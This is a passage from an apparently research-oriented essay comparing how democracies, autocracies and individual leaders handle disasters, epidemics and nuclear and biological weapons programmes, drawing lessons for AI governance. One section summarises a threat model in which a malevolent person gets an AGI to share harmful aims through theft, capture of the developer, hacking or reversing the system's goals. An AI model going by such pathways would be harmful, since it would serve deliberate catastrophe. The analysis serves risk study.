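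The effects of democracy and state capacity may depend on each other. In *Gimme Shelter*, Ahlbom and Povitkina (2016) tested this with data on natural disasters in 125 countries. Governments can limit the harm from an earthquake by enforcing building codes and keeping shelters ready. They measured harm by the number of people per disaster who needed urgent help, such as food, water or medical care, rather than by deaths. They rated democracy with a V-Dem index that also covers how equally citizens share power and public services. They measured quality of government by combining ratings of corruption, law and order, and the bureaucracy. Both scales run from 0 to 10.

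When democracy and quality of government were analyzed separately, a one-point increase in democracy was associated with about 36% fewer people affected, and a one-point increase in quality of government with about 40% fewer. The paper reports 56.5% and 67.5% because of a sign error in converting the coefficients. Controlling for income, population and the frequency of disasters reduces the first effect to 13% and the second to almost zero.

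Ahlbom and Povitkina then let the effect of democracy vary with the quality of government. At a quality score of 2, below the level of Bangladesh, each extra point on the democracy scale is associated with about 30% more people affected. At 6, the level of Poland, it is associated with 15% fewer, and at 9 with 38% fewer. They suggest that evacuations tend to fail in badly administered democracies, while autocrats may mount a strong emergency response to protect their legitimacy.

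Good administration didn't help autocracies in this model either. Among the least democratic countries, better administration went with more people affected. One possible reason is that a competent bureaucracy registers more of the people who need help. The V-Dem data also lacked Singapore, Qatar, Bahrain and Kuwait, the well-run autocracies that would have made the best test. When Ahlbom and Povitkina followed countries over time, changes in democracy and administration had no detectable effect. Institutions change slowly, so an effect may be hard to detect this way, but the result therefore depends on comparisons between very different countries.

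If the pattern carries over to AI, elections would reduce risk only where agencies can carry out what voters demand. An elected government that promises safe AI but has nobody who can test a model would resemble the badly administered democracies in Ahlbom and Povitkina's study.

### Reporting bias

All these studies depend on somebody disclosing what happened. Suppose country A has 200 serious accidents in a decade and discloses 30% of them, while country B has 100 and discloses 90%. The international record would show 60 accidents for A and 90 for B, even though A had twice as many. A researcher who knew both disclosure rates could correct the counts, but those rates are very hard to estimate when accidents are hidden.

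EM-DAT's rules make this error possible because the government decides whether to declare an emergency or appeal for foreign help. A regime that does neither can keep some of its smaller disasters out of the database. Low state capacity has a similar effect even without secrecy, since a government with few inspectors or doctors won't know about many of its accidents and outbreaks.

Concealment can make a country look worse in studies that average over events. Suppose two countries both have nine outbreaks that kill 10 people each and one that kills 200. The open country reports all ten, for an average of 29 deaths. The secretive country hides the small outbreaks but can't hide the large one, so its reported average is 200, about seven times as high.

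McMann and Tisch measured deaths per epidemic, and Ahlbom and Povitkina measured people affected per disaster. If autocracies hide small events, their averages rise, which could exaggerate democracy's advantage in both studies. An autocracy that admits an outbreak but reports only 50 of its 200 deaths creates the opposite error. Autocracies may do both, and nobody has established which error is larger in these data.

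Comparing a country with itself over time avoids bias from underreporting as long as the government discloses a constant share of its accidents. If it always discloses 30%, a 10% fall in real accidents still appears as a 10% fall. But disclosure can change along with governance. A country that becomes less corrupt may also get a freer press, and recorded accidents could then rise while real ones fall. This would make Yamamura's estimate of the harm from corruption too small. It could also explain why Tselios and Tompkins found more disasters under freer governments. AI incident counts have the same problem, because developers also disclose at different rates.

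### Deaths from COVID-19

McMann and Tisch reviewed work up to 2021 and found that early research on COVID-19 reported more deaths in democracies, while later studies found no association. They attribute the early result to the order in which the virus reached different regions and to differences in how countries reported deaths. They left COVID-19 out of their own estimate because the death counts were still provisional. They also found little support for the idea that autocracies reacted faster. Apart from seven countries where the virus arrived in the first months, governments responded quickly regardless of their institutions.

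Excess mortality is a better measure for comparing countries than official COVID-19 deaths. It is the number of deaths from any cause minus the number expected in a normal year, so a government can't lower it by attributing deaths to a different cause. The World Health Organization estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while governments had reported 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19.

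China's count of COVID deaths became least credible after it abandoned its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. Officials reported about 60,000 hospital deaths in the first five weeks, but outside estimates for the whole wave mostly ranged from one to two million. Strict controls had kept deaths low for most of the previous three years, so at least some of China's good results were real.

Democracies also undercounted COVID-19 deaths. Peru raised its official toll from about 69,000 to about 181,000 in 2021, after an expert review. The undercount was due in large part to a shortage of tests, a problem of state capacity. New York state officials left many residents who had died in hospital out of their published count of nursing-home deaths. This was closer to concealment, and the state's attorney general exposed it in January 2021. Both corrections came from inside the country during the pandemic.

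Excess mortality doesn't completely remove reporting bias, because it requires a complete register of deaths. Many poor countries don't have one, and an autocracy can withhold the figures. If autocracies concealed a larger share of their deaths than democracies did, correcting for this would improve the democracies' record relative to the autocracies'.

### From common accidents to rare catastrophes

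EM-DAT's threshold is ten deaths, but a catastrophe could kill many thousands of times as many people, and the record contains very few events near that scale. Nine epidemics in McMann and Tisch's data killed at least 100,000 people, but all occurred before 1930, so none contributes to an estimate that starts in 1963. When McMann and Tisch counted only epidemics with at least 100 deaths, just six observations from democracies remained. They take this as a sign that democracies contain outbreaks before they grow, but having so few observations also leaves almost no evidence about how democracies cope with severe epidemics.

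Rates of common accidents may understate how much careful and careless countries differ in their risk of catastrophe. Suppose one safeguard failing causes a minor accident, but a catastrophe requires three to fail at once. Each safeguard fails 10% of the time in a careful country and 20% of the time in a careless one. The careless country then has twice as many minor accidents but eight times as many catastrophes (0.8% against 0.1%). This assumes the safeguards fail independently. If a single cause can disable all three, such as an order from the ruler to ignore every warning, we can infer very little about the rate of catastrophes from the rate of minor accidents.

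Learning, however, may give democracies a larger advantage with common accidents than with the first accident of a new kind. Officials and voters see the results of frequent accidents, so an elected government that neglects road safety or cholera may lose votes at the next election. Voters have no results to judge when a kind of catastrophe has never happened.

Small accidents are also easier to hide than large ones, so reporting bias distorts counts of minor accidents more than the record of the worst disasters. Famine is extreme and hard to hide indefinitely, so it may be a better guide to catastrophe risk than industrial accidents. Ahlbom and Povitkina note that the economist Amartya Sen credited elections and free newspapers with eliminating famines. But a famine develops over months, which gives newspapers time to report it and governments time to respond, while an AI accident might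 develop too quickly for that.

The choice of countries also biases these studies. Poor countries supply most of the epidemics and many of the accidents, so the results depend heavily on differences in hospitals, bribery and basic administration. The United States and China both have functioning hospitals and inspectors. Differences in general capacity should therefore matter less between them than across the whole sample, although either could still lack the technical capacity to oversee AI.

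Finally, most of these estimates concern averages, so they would miss the extra risk of catastrophe if decisions vary more in autocracies. Part of that variation should come from differences among the people in charge, which national accident statistics don't measure.

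## Studies of leaders: competence and malevolence

A leader's effect on a country is hard to separate from the conditions that brought the leader to power. American voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Comparing growth under different leaders would therefore partly measure how growth affects who stays in office.

### Deaths in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards probably reflects the change of leader. They left out assassinations, because an assassin may be reacting to the state of the country. That left 57 deaths between 1945 and 2000 with usable growth data. For each, they compared average growth in the five years before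 and after the death, leaving out the year of the death.

Growth should fall when a good leader dies and rise when a bad one does, so the changes could cancel out in an average, and the average change was in fact close to zero. Jones and Olken therefore measured how large the changes were in either direction. Their statistic squares each change and compares it with what the country's ordinary ups and downs in growth would produce, so it should be about 1 if leaders don't matter. It was 1.31 across all 57 deaths, 1.62 for the 29 autocrats, and 1.00 for the 22 democratic leaders. The overall effect disappeared when they moved the comparison back to five or six years before each death, as it should if the deaths caused it.

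In autocracies, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds an estimated 2.1 percentage points a year to growth. At that rate, ten years under a ruler two standard deviations below average would leave incomes about a third lower than ten years under an average one. This fits the prediction that outcomes vary more under unchecked rulers. It doesn't mean that autocrats are worse on average, since growth rose after some of them died and fell after others did.

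The evidence that autocrats matter is stronger than the evidence that democratic leaders don't, because the democratic result is based on only 22 deaths. Even if democratic leaders had as large an effect as autocrats, relative to ordinary fluctuations, a statistic of 1.00 or lower would occur about one time in 12.

Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found strong effects for the nine who ruled without political parties and none for the 15 whose countries had them. This suggests that China's leaders should matter less than personalist dictators, provided the party constrains them. Having a ruling party may not be enough, since China had one under Mao and growth still rose from 1.7% a year during his rule to 5.9% afterwards.

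Jones and Olken found no leader effects in the poorest third of countries. They speculate that a ruler can't do much, good or bad, through a state that barely functions. This is a guess, since the group includes only 15 leader deaths, but it suggests that a bad ruler is more dangerous at the head of a capable state.

Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil conflicts. They note that conflicts are rare enough that their sample might have missed an effect. Their study is good evidence that an unconstrained leader can affect a whole economy, but it provides very little evidence about conflict, the outcome closest to mass death.

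### Which leaders are competent?

Timothy Besley, José Montalvo and Marta Reynal-Querol used a similar method in "Do Educated Leaders Matter?" (2011), with data on more than 1,000 leaders from 1875 to 2004. They too found that leaders affect growth, and that growth was higher under more educated leaders. Education is one of the few possible signs of competence available for so many leaders. But Nicholas Carnes and Noam Lupu later examined data on national leaders, American members of Congress and Brazilian mayors, and found no consistent advantage for politicians with a college degree.

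A leader's degree is only a rough measure of competence, because competence also depends on taking expert advice. A ruler with no scientific training who listens to engineers might govern frontier AI better than a physicist who ignores them.

One could instead judge leaders by their results. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated how much individual leaders contributed to economic growth and how precise each estimate was. Few leaders' contributions were statistically significant. This is compatible with Jones and Olken's result, because leaders can matter as a group even when the data are too noisy to identify the good ones.

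Jones and Olken's figures show that growth is a noisy measure of a leader's contribution. In the countries they studied, annual growth has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, while leaders' effects on growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Averaging over five years reduces the noise to 2.7 points, if each year's fluctuation is independent. If a country grows 4 points faster than its norm during a leader's first five years, the best estimate of the leader's own contribution is only about 1 point, and the rest is probably luck. After 20 years of the same performance, the estimate would be only about 2.2 points.

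A dictator's reputation for economic success is therefore weak evidence that he is competent, and weaker evidence that he would manage AI well. A record of avoiding catastrophes is even weaker evidence, because most leaders, good or bad, will never have faced one.

### Rating autocrats from a distance

Some researchers have tried to measure rulers' personalities to learn about their aims rather than their competence. In "The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen" (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros used a survey in which experts rated candidates in national elections around the world. The experts rated the small group of autocrats as less agreeable and less emotionally stable than the other candidates, and higher in narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance), psychopathy (a lack of empathy and guilt) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

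Most of the experts have presumably never met the people they rated. They also know which ones have jailed journalists or rivals, and may infer a cruel personality from those acts. If they do, we can't use the ratings to determine whether personality caused the acts. The American Psychiatric Association considers it unethical for psychiatrists to give a professional opinion on a public figure they haven't examined, partly for this reason.

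Politicians also manage how they appear. A nationalist candidate may gain votes by seeming ruthless, whereas Stalin often made a show of modesty. And even with accurate ratings, we would not know whether malevolent people become autocrats or whether years of unchecked power make people more malevolent.

A survey of election candidates also can't include some rulers who matter for frontier AI, such as Xi Jinping and the monarchs of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, because they never stand in a contested election.

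### The case for worrying about malevolent rulers

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that malevolent people are over-represented among dictators and could do lasting harm with advanced technology. They defined malevolence by the three traits in Nai and Toros's survey plus sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering. People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others.

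Their explanation is that such people want power more than most and have fewer scruples about how they get it. This should help especially during revolutions and civil wars, when someone who won't betray or kill a rival may not survive. They think elections probably select more trustworthy leaders, but they also cite research suggesting that malevolent traits are unusually common among business executives. An American AI company could have a malevolent chief executive, who would have more direct control over its models than most politicians do.

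The share of rulers who are malevolent depends on how strong this selection is. If 1% of people are highly malevolent and they are ten times as likely as anyone else to reach supreme power, they will make up about 9% of rulers. To make up half, they would have to be 99 times as likely. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it probably differs a great deal between a country emerging from civil war and one where a party committee picks the next leader.

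Althaus and Baumann also think the most dangerous malevolent people are hard to spot. Psychologists often study psychopathy in prisoners, many of whom are impulsive. Somebody with the same lack of conscience but better self-control may never be caught committing a crime. Other leaders have also misjudged such people. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman believed that Stalin would keep his agreements.

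Past dictators eventually died, and their successors could reverse what they had done. Advanced technology might remove this limit. A malevolent ruler could use an AI system to make his regime permanent or to pursue his aims after his death. He might also start arms races or take reckless risks in a crisis. Althaus and Baumann call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to such outcomes fairly weak, and accept that incompetence, indifference and coordination failures cause more of the world's largest problems than malevolence does.

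Their historical evidence comes from tracing the worst atrocities back to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. This can easily miss malevolent rulers who did comparatively little harm and unremarkable ones who presided over mass death. A fair test would take all the rulers of some period, rate them on what people knew before they gained power, and then check which ones went on to commit mass killings.

### Would a different ruler have killed as many?

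Critics reply that incentives explain mass killing better than personality does. In selectorate theory, a ruler who depends on a few generals and police chiefs can stay in office by rewarding them and terrorising everyone else, whatever his temperament. Many dictators have purged officers who might lead a coup, which makes Stalin's purge of the army look less like a product of his personality. In a democracy, murdering opponents usually hurts a leader more than it helps, so even a malevolent president may not kill anyone.

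Data that James Vreeland published in 2008 on 109 dictatorships between 1985 and 1996 give this view some support. Torture was more common in dictatorships with more than one legal party than in the rest. A theory based on cruel personalities would probably predict the opposite, since the cruellest rulers should tolerate the least opposition. Incentives could explain this pattern. When a regime permits some dissent, more people test the limits, and the regime tortures them to enforce those limits. But the difference was small. The average torture score was 3.1 in the multiparty dictatorships and 2.8 in the others, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 1.1, so personality could still explain much of the variation.

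Fear of coups also explains the murder of generals much better than the murder of peasants. And incentives affect which personalities reach the top. Someone unwilling to kill rivals is less likely to seek a post that requires it, and more likely to flee or step down if he gets it. After several coups, the man in charge will probably be one who was willing to kill, so Althaus and Baumann could be right about him, and so could the critics.

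Comparing successive rulers under the same institutions can help show how much a ruler's personality matters. Repression in the Soviet Union eased within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, although the party, the secret police and the official ideology all remained. This suggests that personality mattered, but political incentives may also explain the change. Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's notoriously cruel police chief, was behind that month's amnesty, which freed more than a million prisoners. He was competing for the succession and needed allies. Jones and Olken's method could extend the comparison to mass killing, but very few rulers have died of natural causes while a mass killing was under way.

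If leaders' behavior depends mostly on incentives, strengthening courts and legislatures is more useful than vetting candidates. If it depends mostly on personality, vetting could help. Althaus and Baumann propose research into tests of malevolence that are hard to fake, but they concede that a government could misuse such tests by declaring its opponents psychopaths. This misuse would be easiest in autocracies, where vetting would otherwise be most valuable.

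### Ideological fanaticism

A ruler can also cause mass death out of conviction. Althaus's later work, *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, identifies three features that Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism share. Fanatics are certain that their beliefs and morals are right, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. Althaus looks at the ten worst atrocities since 1800 and considers fanaticism a main cause of eight. Among these are the crimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and China's Taiping Rebellion in the nineteenth century.

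The count overlaps with the argument about malevolence, since the same three dictators appear in both. Malevolent people may be drawn to violent ideologies, and questionnaire studies find that people with malevolent traits are more likely to endorse political violence. But either can occur without the other. A fanatic may be honest and kind to his friends, in which case no test for malevolence would identify him. Unlike a ruler's personality, the ideology he adopts can also outlive him.

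Fanaticism could also matter more in the future. Most political disputes now concern how to achieve things nearly everyone wants, such as jobs and lower prices. Althaus suggests that if AI creates enough abundance to satisfy these wants, the remaining disputes may be about what people value for its own sake, and fanatics are the least willing to compromise on that. In a discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reply contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no wish to make anyone suffer. A conqueror might accept a bargain or change his mind, but a fanatic who believes his enemies deserve endless punishment might use a powerful AI system to inflict it.

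One commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that mass violence can also come from worldviews that seem rational and benevolent to those who hold them. The commenter cites Indonesia in 1965–66, where anti-communist massacres killed between 500,000 and 1 million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. This matters for comparing regimes because elected governments can support mass killing abroad while remaining democratic at home, and a count that attributes each atrocity only to the government that carried it out would omit their role.

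The three criteria for fanaticism are useful only if they can identify fanatics before the killing starts. If every mass killing is taken as proof that somebody was a fanatic, the claim that fanaticism causes mass killing becomes true by definition. Arguing that the killers in Indonesia were themselves fanatical by these criteria would therefore require evidence from before the killing.

### From a malevolent person to an AI catastrophe

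A malevolent person needs more than the desire for an AI catastrophe to cause one. In *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, Buhler (2023) sets out the other conditions that would have to be met in the case of AGI, without assigning probabilities. The dangerous preferences in his scheme are those that value death, destruction, conflict or punishment for their own sake.

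In the main branch, someone with such preferences gets an AGI to share them. He could build it himself, either by competing honestly or by using information stolen from the leading developer, but his system must then avoid being immediately overpowered by a rival AGI. Alternatively, he could take control of the leading developer's system as a senior employee, as an official in a political body with coercive power over the company, or as a hacker who corrupts the system beyond repair.

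The other branch starts with someone whose preferences are too mild to cause a catastrophe by themselves. The AGI might develop them into something worse, either because it tries to work out what he would want on reflection or because the attempt to align it goes wrong in an unlucky way. He might also attack a system built to promote human welfare and reverse its goal, so that it tries to reduce welfare. Buhler thinks much the same scheme applies to preferences for conflict, which could lead to war between AGIs.

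Regime type matters most when the leader is an official with coercive power. An autocrat who controls the courts and the security services can order a developer to hand over its system, and an ambitious politician might use AI to become such an autocrat. In a democracy, the developer can sue and officials can refuse to carry out the order. These protections depend on the quality of the courts and on officials' willingness to resign.

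Regime type matters less for theft and hacking, because good security at the developer stops spies whatever their personality. A capable state can help provide that security.

The main branch requires an AGI that reliably adopts its controller's aims. Developers need the same reliability to prevent a loss of control, so technical progress on it would make accidents less likely and deliberate harm easier.

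### When competence makes a ruler more dangerous

A ruler's competence has a similar double effect, which a small invented model can illustrate. Score malevolence, *m*, and competence, *c*, from 0 to 1, and suppose that over some period:

- the risk of a deliberate catastrophe is 0.10 × *m* × *c*
- the risk of an accidental catastrophe is 0.04 × (1 − *c*)

The total risk is approximately their sum, 0.04 + *c* × (0.10*m* − 0.04), so extra competence lowers it if *m* is below 0.4 and raises it if *m* is above 0.4.

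| Malevolence | Total risk at competence 0.2 | Total risk at competence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.2 | 3.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 0.7 | 4.6% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 9.4% |

A dictator who chooses loyalty over competence makes accidents more likely, but if he is malevolent enough, that choice still makes the world safer overall.

Most rulers are presumably not fully malevolent. If one in ten has a malevolence of 1 and the rest have 0, raising every ruler's competence from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the average risk from 3.4% to 1.3%. But the malevolent tenth then accounts for 72% of the remaining risk, up from 15%.

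If veto holders block half of all deliberate harm, the coefficient falls from 0.10 to 0.05, and extra competence raises total risk only when malevolence exceeds 0.8. If they block 60% or more, it never does. On these assumptions, voters in a country with strong courts and a strong legislature can safely prefer the most capable candidate, while voters in a country without them have to worry much more about character.

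The model also assumes that an incompetent ruler can't do deliberate harm. AI could weaken that assumption by supplying the planning and expertise he lacks. If deliberate risk became 0.10 × *m* regardless of the ruler's competence, making him more competent would only reduce accidents, and the reversal at 0.4 would disappear.

To replace the 0.04, researchers would need the rate of serious AI accidents under badly run governments and some idea of how much the leader matters compared with the developer's managers. Data on near misses could help, but only if governments and companies disclosed them at similar rates. The 0.10 is harder to replace because it depends on how often malevolent rulers would attempt something catastrophic, whether AI would give them the means, and how often their own officials would stop them. Past rulers who wanted weapons of mass destruction provide partial evidence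 on all three.

Researchers would also need to know how malevolence is distributed among rulers in each kind of regime, and whether malevolent rulers tend to be more or less competent than others. Raters could score accounts of leaders' lives before they took power, with names and later events removed, which would avoid some of the circularity in Nai and Toros's ratings. Finally, researchers would have to decide what counts as deliberate. The famine under Mao, for example, began with a disastrous policy, but Mao kept taking grain from starving provinces after officials had told him about the deaths.

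## Nuclear and biological weapons programmes: who tried and who succeeded

Governments have made about 17 serious attempts to build nuclear weapons since 1942. Political scientists have recorded who tried, how long each attempt took and who gave up. Their records help show how often different kinds of rulers seek a technology capable of mass destruction, and how often they get it.

### Which regimes tried

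Most earlier studies found that democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, suspected that these studies had missed an effect by treating all autocracies alike. They expected personalist dictators to want nuclear weapons more than other rulers. Such a dictator often fears foreign intervention, but an army strong enough to prevent it could also overthrow him. A nuclear programme puts the new military power in the hands of scientists, who are much less likely than soldiers to stage a coup. There are also few people in his government who could block the programme because of its cost or the risk of sanctions.

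Way and Weeks recorded whether each country's government was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009, dropping countries that had already acquired them. They measured personalism mainly with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. These questions concern the leader's own power more than the structure of the regime, so Stalin and Mao count as personalist even though they ruled through a party, while Khrushchev does not.

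Way and Weeks used two lists of nuclear programme dates. On one, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 5.4% of their years, compared with 2.7% for all other regimes. On the other, the figures were 7% and 2.1%. The gap could partly reflect incompetent regimes spending decades on projects that others finish in a few years. Way and Weeks therefore estimated the chance that a country without a programme would start one in a given year, which was 2.4 to 3.2 times as high in personalist regimes. In a separate test of which countries were pursuing the bomb, other autocracies didn't differ significantly from democracies.

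These figures come from a 2012 draft, and the final version was published in a journal in 2014. The evidence on programme starts is thin because one list has only 17 and the other 15, and four of the eight estimates are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The leader's background may also explain part of the effect. Fuhrmann (2015) reported that former rebels are especially likely to seek nuclear weapons. Mao was both a former rebel and a personalist ruler, so his programme fits either explanation.

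Most of the first countries to build nuclear weapons were democracies when they started: the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. The American project had very little outside oversight. Vice President Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it until Franklin Roosevelt died in April 1945. Four months later, Truman's government used nuclear weapons in war, which no other government has done.

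### Why later projects did worse

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans asked why some nuclear weapons projects succeed and others don't. He counted seven that began before 1970, all of which succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began between 1970 and 2010, only three had succeeded by the time he wrote, after about 17 years on average. Yet the later projects could draw on basic science that was already public, and most of the countries behind them had already run a research reactor.

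Hymans blames bad management for the failure of nuclear weapons projects. In his account, nuclear scientists work well when the government gives them ample resources, lets them control their own work and wins their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. A ruler who overrides them ruins the project, and he can do this most easily in what Hymans calls a neo-patrimonial state, where officials depend on his favour and rules don't restrain him. In a state with a professional bureaucracy, institutions limit his interference.

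In an interview with The Diplomat (2012), Hymans accepted that export controls and inspections had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons in recent years, but he thought the most important reason was weak institutions inside the countries trying to build them. These causes are hard to separate with so few cases. The 17-year average comes from only three countries: South Africa (5 years), Pakistan (18) and North Korea (29). Without North Korea it would be 11.5 years. Some failures had little to do with management. South Korea, then a dictatorship with a capable state, gave up under American pressure in the 1970s, and an Israeli air strike destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007.

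China is a harder case for Hymans, because it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting, even though Mao interfered in almost everything. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who managed the project and protected its scientists from political campaigns. He also argues that the project did best when a faction around Liu Shaoqi, who favoured orderly administration, had more power than Mao's. China's submarine-launched missile programme, which lacked the same protection, took about two decades.

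*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) contains three reviews of Hymans's book and his reply. One reviewer, Gaurav Kampani, objected that politicians interfered more in Mao's bomb project than in Saddam Hussein's, yet Mao's succeeded. Another, Matthew Fuhrmann, pointed out that the United States finished fastest despite scoring below Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. Hymans replied that the index is crude and that "institutions are not destiny", because an exceptional manager can overcome them. This is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because whenever a badly governed state succeeds, one can look for an exceptional manager like General Nie to explain it.

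### Iraq and Libya

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) reconstructs the Iraqi and Libyan nuclear programmes from documents and interviews with the people involved. Braut-Hegghammer found that the rulers often couldn't tell what their scientists were doing, whereas Hymans emphasises rulers who interfere too much.

Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had both deliberately weakened their states so that nobody else could use them as a base of power. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam fragmented the Iraqi state and Gaddafi dismantled the Libyan one. In a fragmented state, agencies don't share information, so only the leadership can put it together, which creates a bottleneck for planning and reporting. The leader can either manage every detail himself, probably without the expertise to do it, or delegate to scientists he can't monitor.

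Iraq's scientists used their freedom to do basic research that contributed little to a weapon, according to Asmussen (2017), in a review of *Unclear Physics*. Rival groups also duplicated each other's work. Progress improved after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981 and the regime took firmer control of the programme, which suggests that political control is not always harmful. Kampani made a similar point against Hymans, noting that Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and got few results. Kampani blamed the project's leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, who insisted on his own method of enriching uranium instead of a proven one and kept his staff from sharing information.

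Interference became much worse after 1987, when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over. According to a New York Review of Books essay on the book, he had no technical competence and announced absurd deadlines, and the scientists placated him with technical reports he couldn't understand. Even so, Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq might have built a bomb during the 1990s if Saddam hadn't invaded Kuwait, according to the Vienna research centre VCDNP's summary of her 2017 seminar.

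Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. At independence, it had about 20 university graduates, and 94% of the population couldn't read or write. Gaddafi made the shortage of skills worse by replacing ministries with revolutionary committees. The International Atomic Energy Agency sent instructors to teach nuclear physics and engineering, but nobody attended the lectures. In the late 1990s Libya turned to the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan for centrifuges and a Chinese bomb design, but its staff couldn't make the equipment work. At one point, Libyan officials believed they were five years from a bomb. Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003.

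Low state capacity protected other countries from these two bombs, but Iraq did succeed in making chemical weapons, which are much easier to produce, and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with them at Halabja in 1988. A state's incompetence therefore provides less protection when the technology is easier to build.

### Stalin's bomb and North Korea's

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after it began a full-scale project. Only the United States was faster. Stalin had killed or imprisoned many of the country's experts in the previous decade, and he put Lavrentiy Beria, who had run the secret police, in charge of the project.

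Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, and Beria had Soviet scientists copy it even though they were working on a better one. Historians usually estimate that spying saved a year or two. The programme also needed uranium mines, reactors and a chemical plant, which the Soviet state could build quickly, partly with prison labour.

Stalin also seems to have known when to leave experts alone. The New York Review of Books relates, as hearsay, that when Beria complained about physicists' ideological errors, Stalin replied, "We can shoot them later." The story fits a better-documented event in 1949, when officials cancelled a conference that would have attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois science. They probably cancelled it because the bomb depended on both theories.

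Researchers disagree about whether this case is an exception to Hymans's thesis. Fuhrmann thinks it is, because he calls Stalin's state neo-patrimonial. Way and Weeks consider it personalist but not neo-patrimonial, because one man dominated a highly developed bureaucracy. Way and Weeks's reading seems better, and it implies that a personalist ruler with a capable state can be very effective. The project was much worse at safety than at building the bomb. Mayak, its plutonium plant in the Urals, dumped radioactive waste into a river that villages downstream used for drinking water, and many of its workers developed radiation sickness.

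North Korea, by contrast, is a poor personalist regime that succeeded, though slowly. Hymans dates its nuclear project from 1980 to its first minimally successful test in 2009. The Kim family kept funding the programme through the famine of the 1990s, which killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. A government that had to answer to voters, or even to a strong ruling party, would have found this much harder.

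In 2013, Kampani could still describe North Korea as hugely unsuccessful at building reliable warheads and long-range missiles. By the end of 2017, the country had tested a bomb several times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. Other governments failed to stop the programme, even though its inefficiency gave them more than two decades to do so.

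### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, and expanded it after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans the development and possession of such weapons but provides for no inspections. The United States had already ended its offensive programme in 1969, on President Nixon's orders. Within two years of signing, Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. Its scientists worked on antibiotic-resistant plague and anthrax, among other agents. By most estimates, the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people.

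This happened under Leonid Brezhnev, who shared power with other party leaders, so it was the work of a dominant-party regime with high state capacity rather than a lone dictator. Senior scientists had lobbied for it because military money would pay for modern genetics research. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director, later said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too.

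On 2 April 1979, a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) released anthrax spores that killed at least 66 people. The death toll could have been far higher if the wind had not carried the spores away from most of the city, which had about 1.2 million inhabitants. According to Alibek, workers had removed a clogged filter, and the next shift started the machinery without knowing it was missing. Nobody has independently confirmed this account.

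Soviet authorities blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. They didn't tell the city's doctors about the release, and a local pathologist, Faina Abramova, identified anthrax from an autopsy more than a week after the release. The KGB confiscated hospital records, but Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg hid tissue samples and notes. In 1988, Soviet officials presented the meat explanation to audiences in the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had investigated the outbreak, found it plausible. People abroad could debate the cause freely, but they could still reach the wrong answer while the Soviet state controlled the evidence.

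The truth came out in stages as the regime weakened. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private, but Soviet officials kept denying that the programme existed. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, acknowledged that the military had caused it. Alibek left for the United States the same year.

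Abramova, Grinberg and colleagues then published autopsy findings showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. In "The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979" (1994), Meselson and colleagues showed that the spores came from the military plant. They interviewed survivors and relatives of the dead, and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran south from the plant to the edge of the city. Sheep and cows had died in villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

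The programme continued after the accident. In the early 1980s, the Soviet government built a larger anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, and Alibek took charge of it. An elected government would have faced demands to close such a programme if voters had found out about the deaths, but it too might have kept the deaths secret.

### Accidents in the American weapons complex

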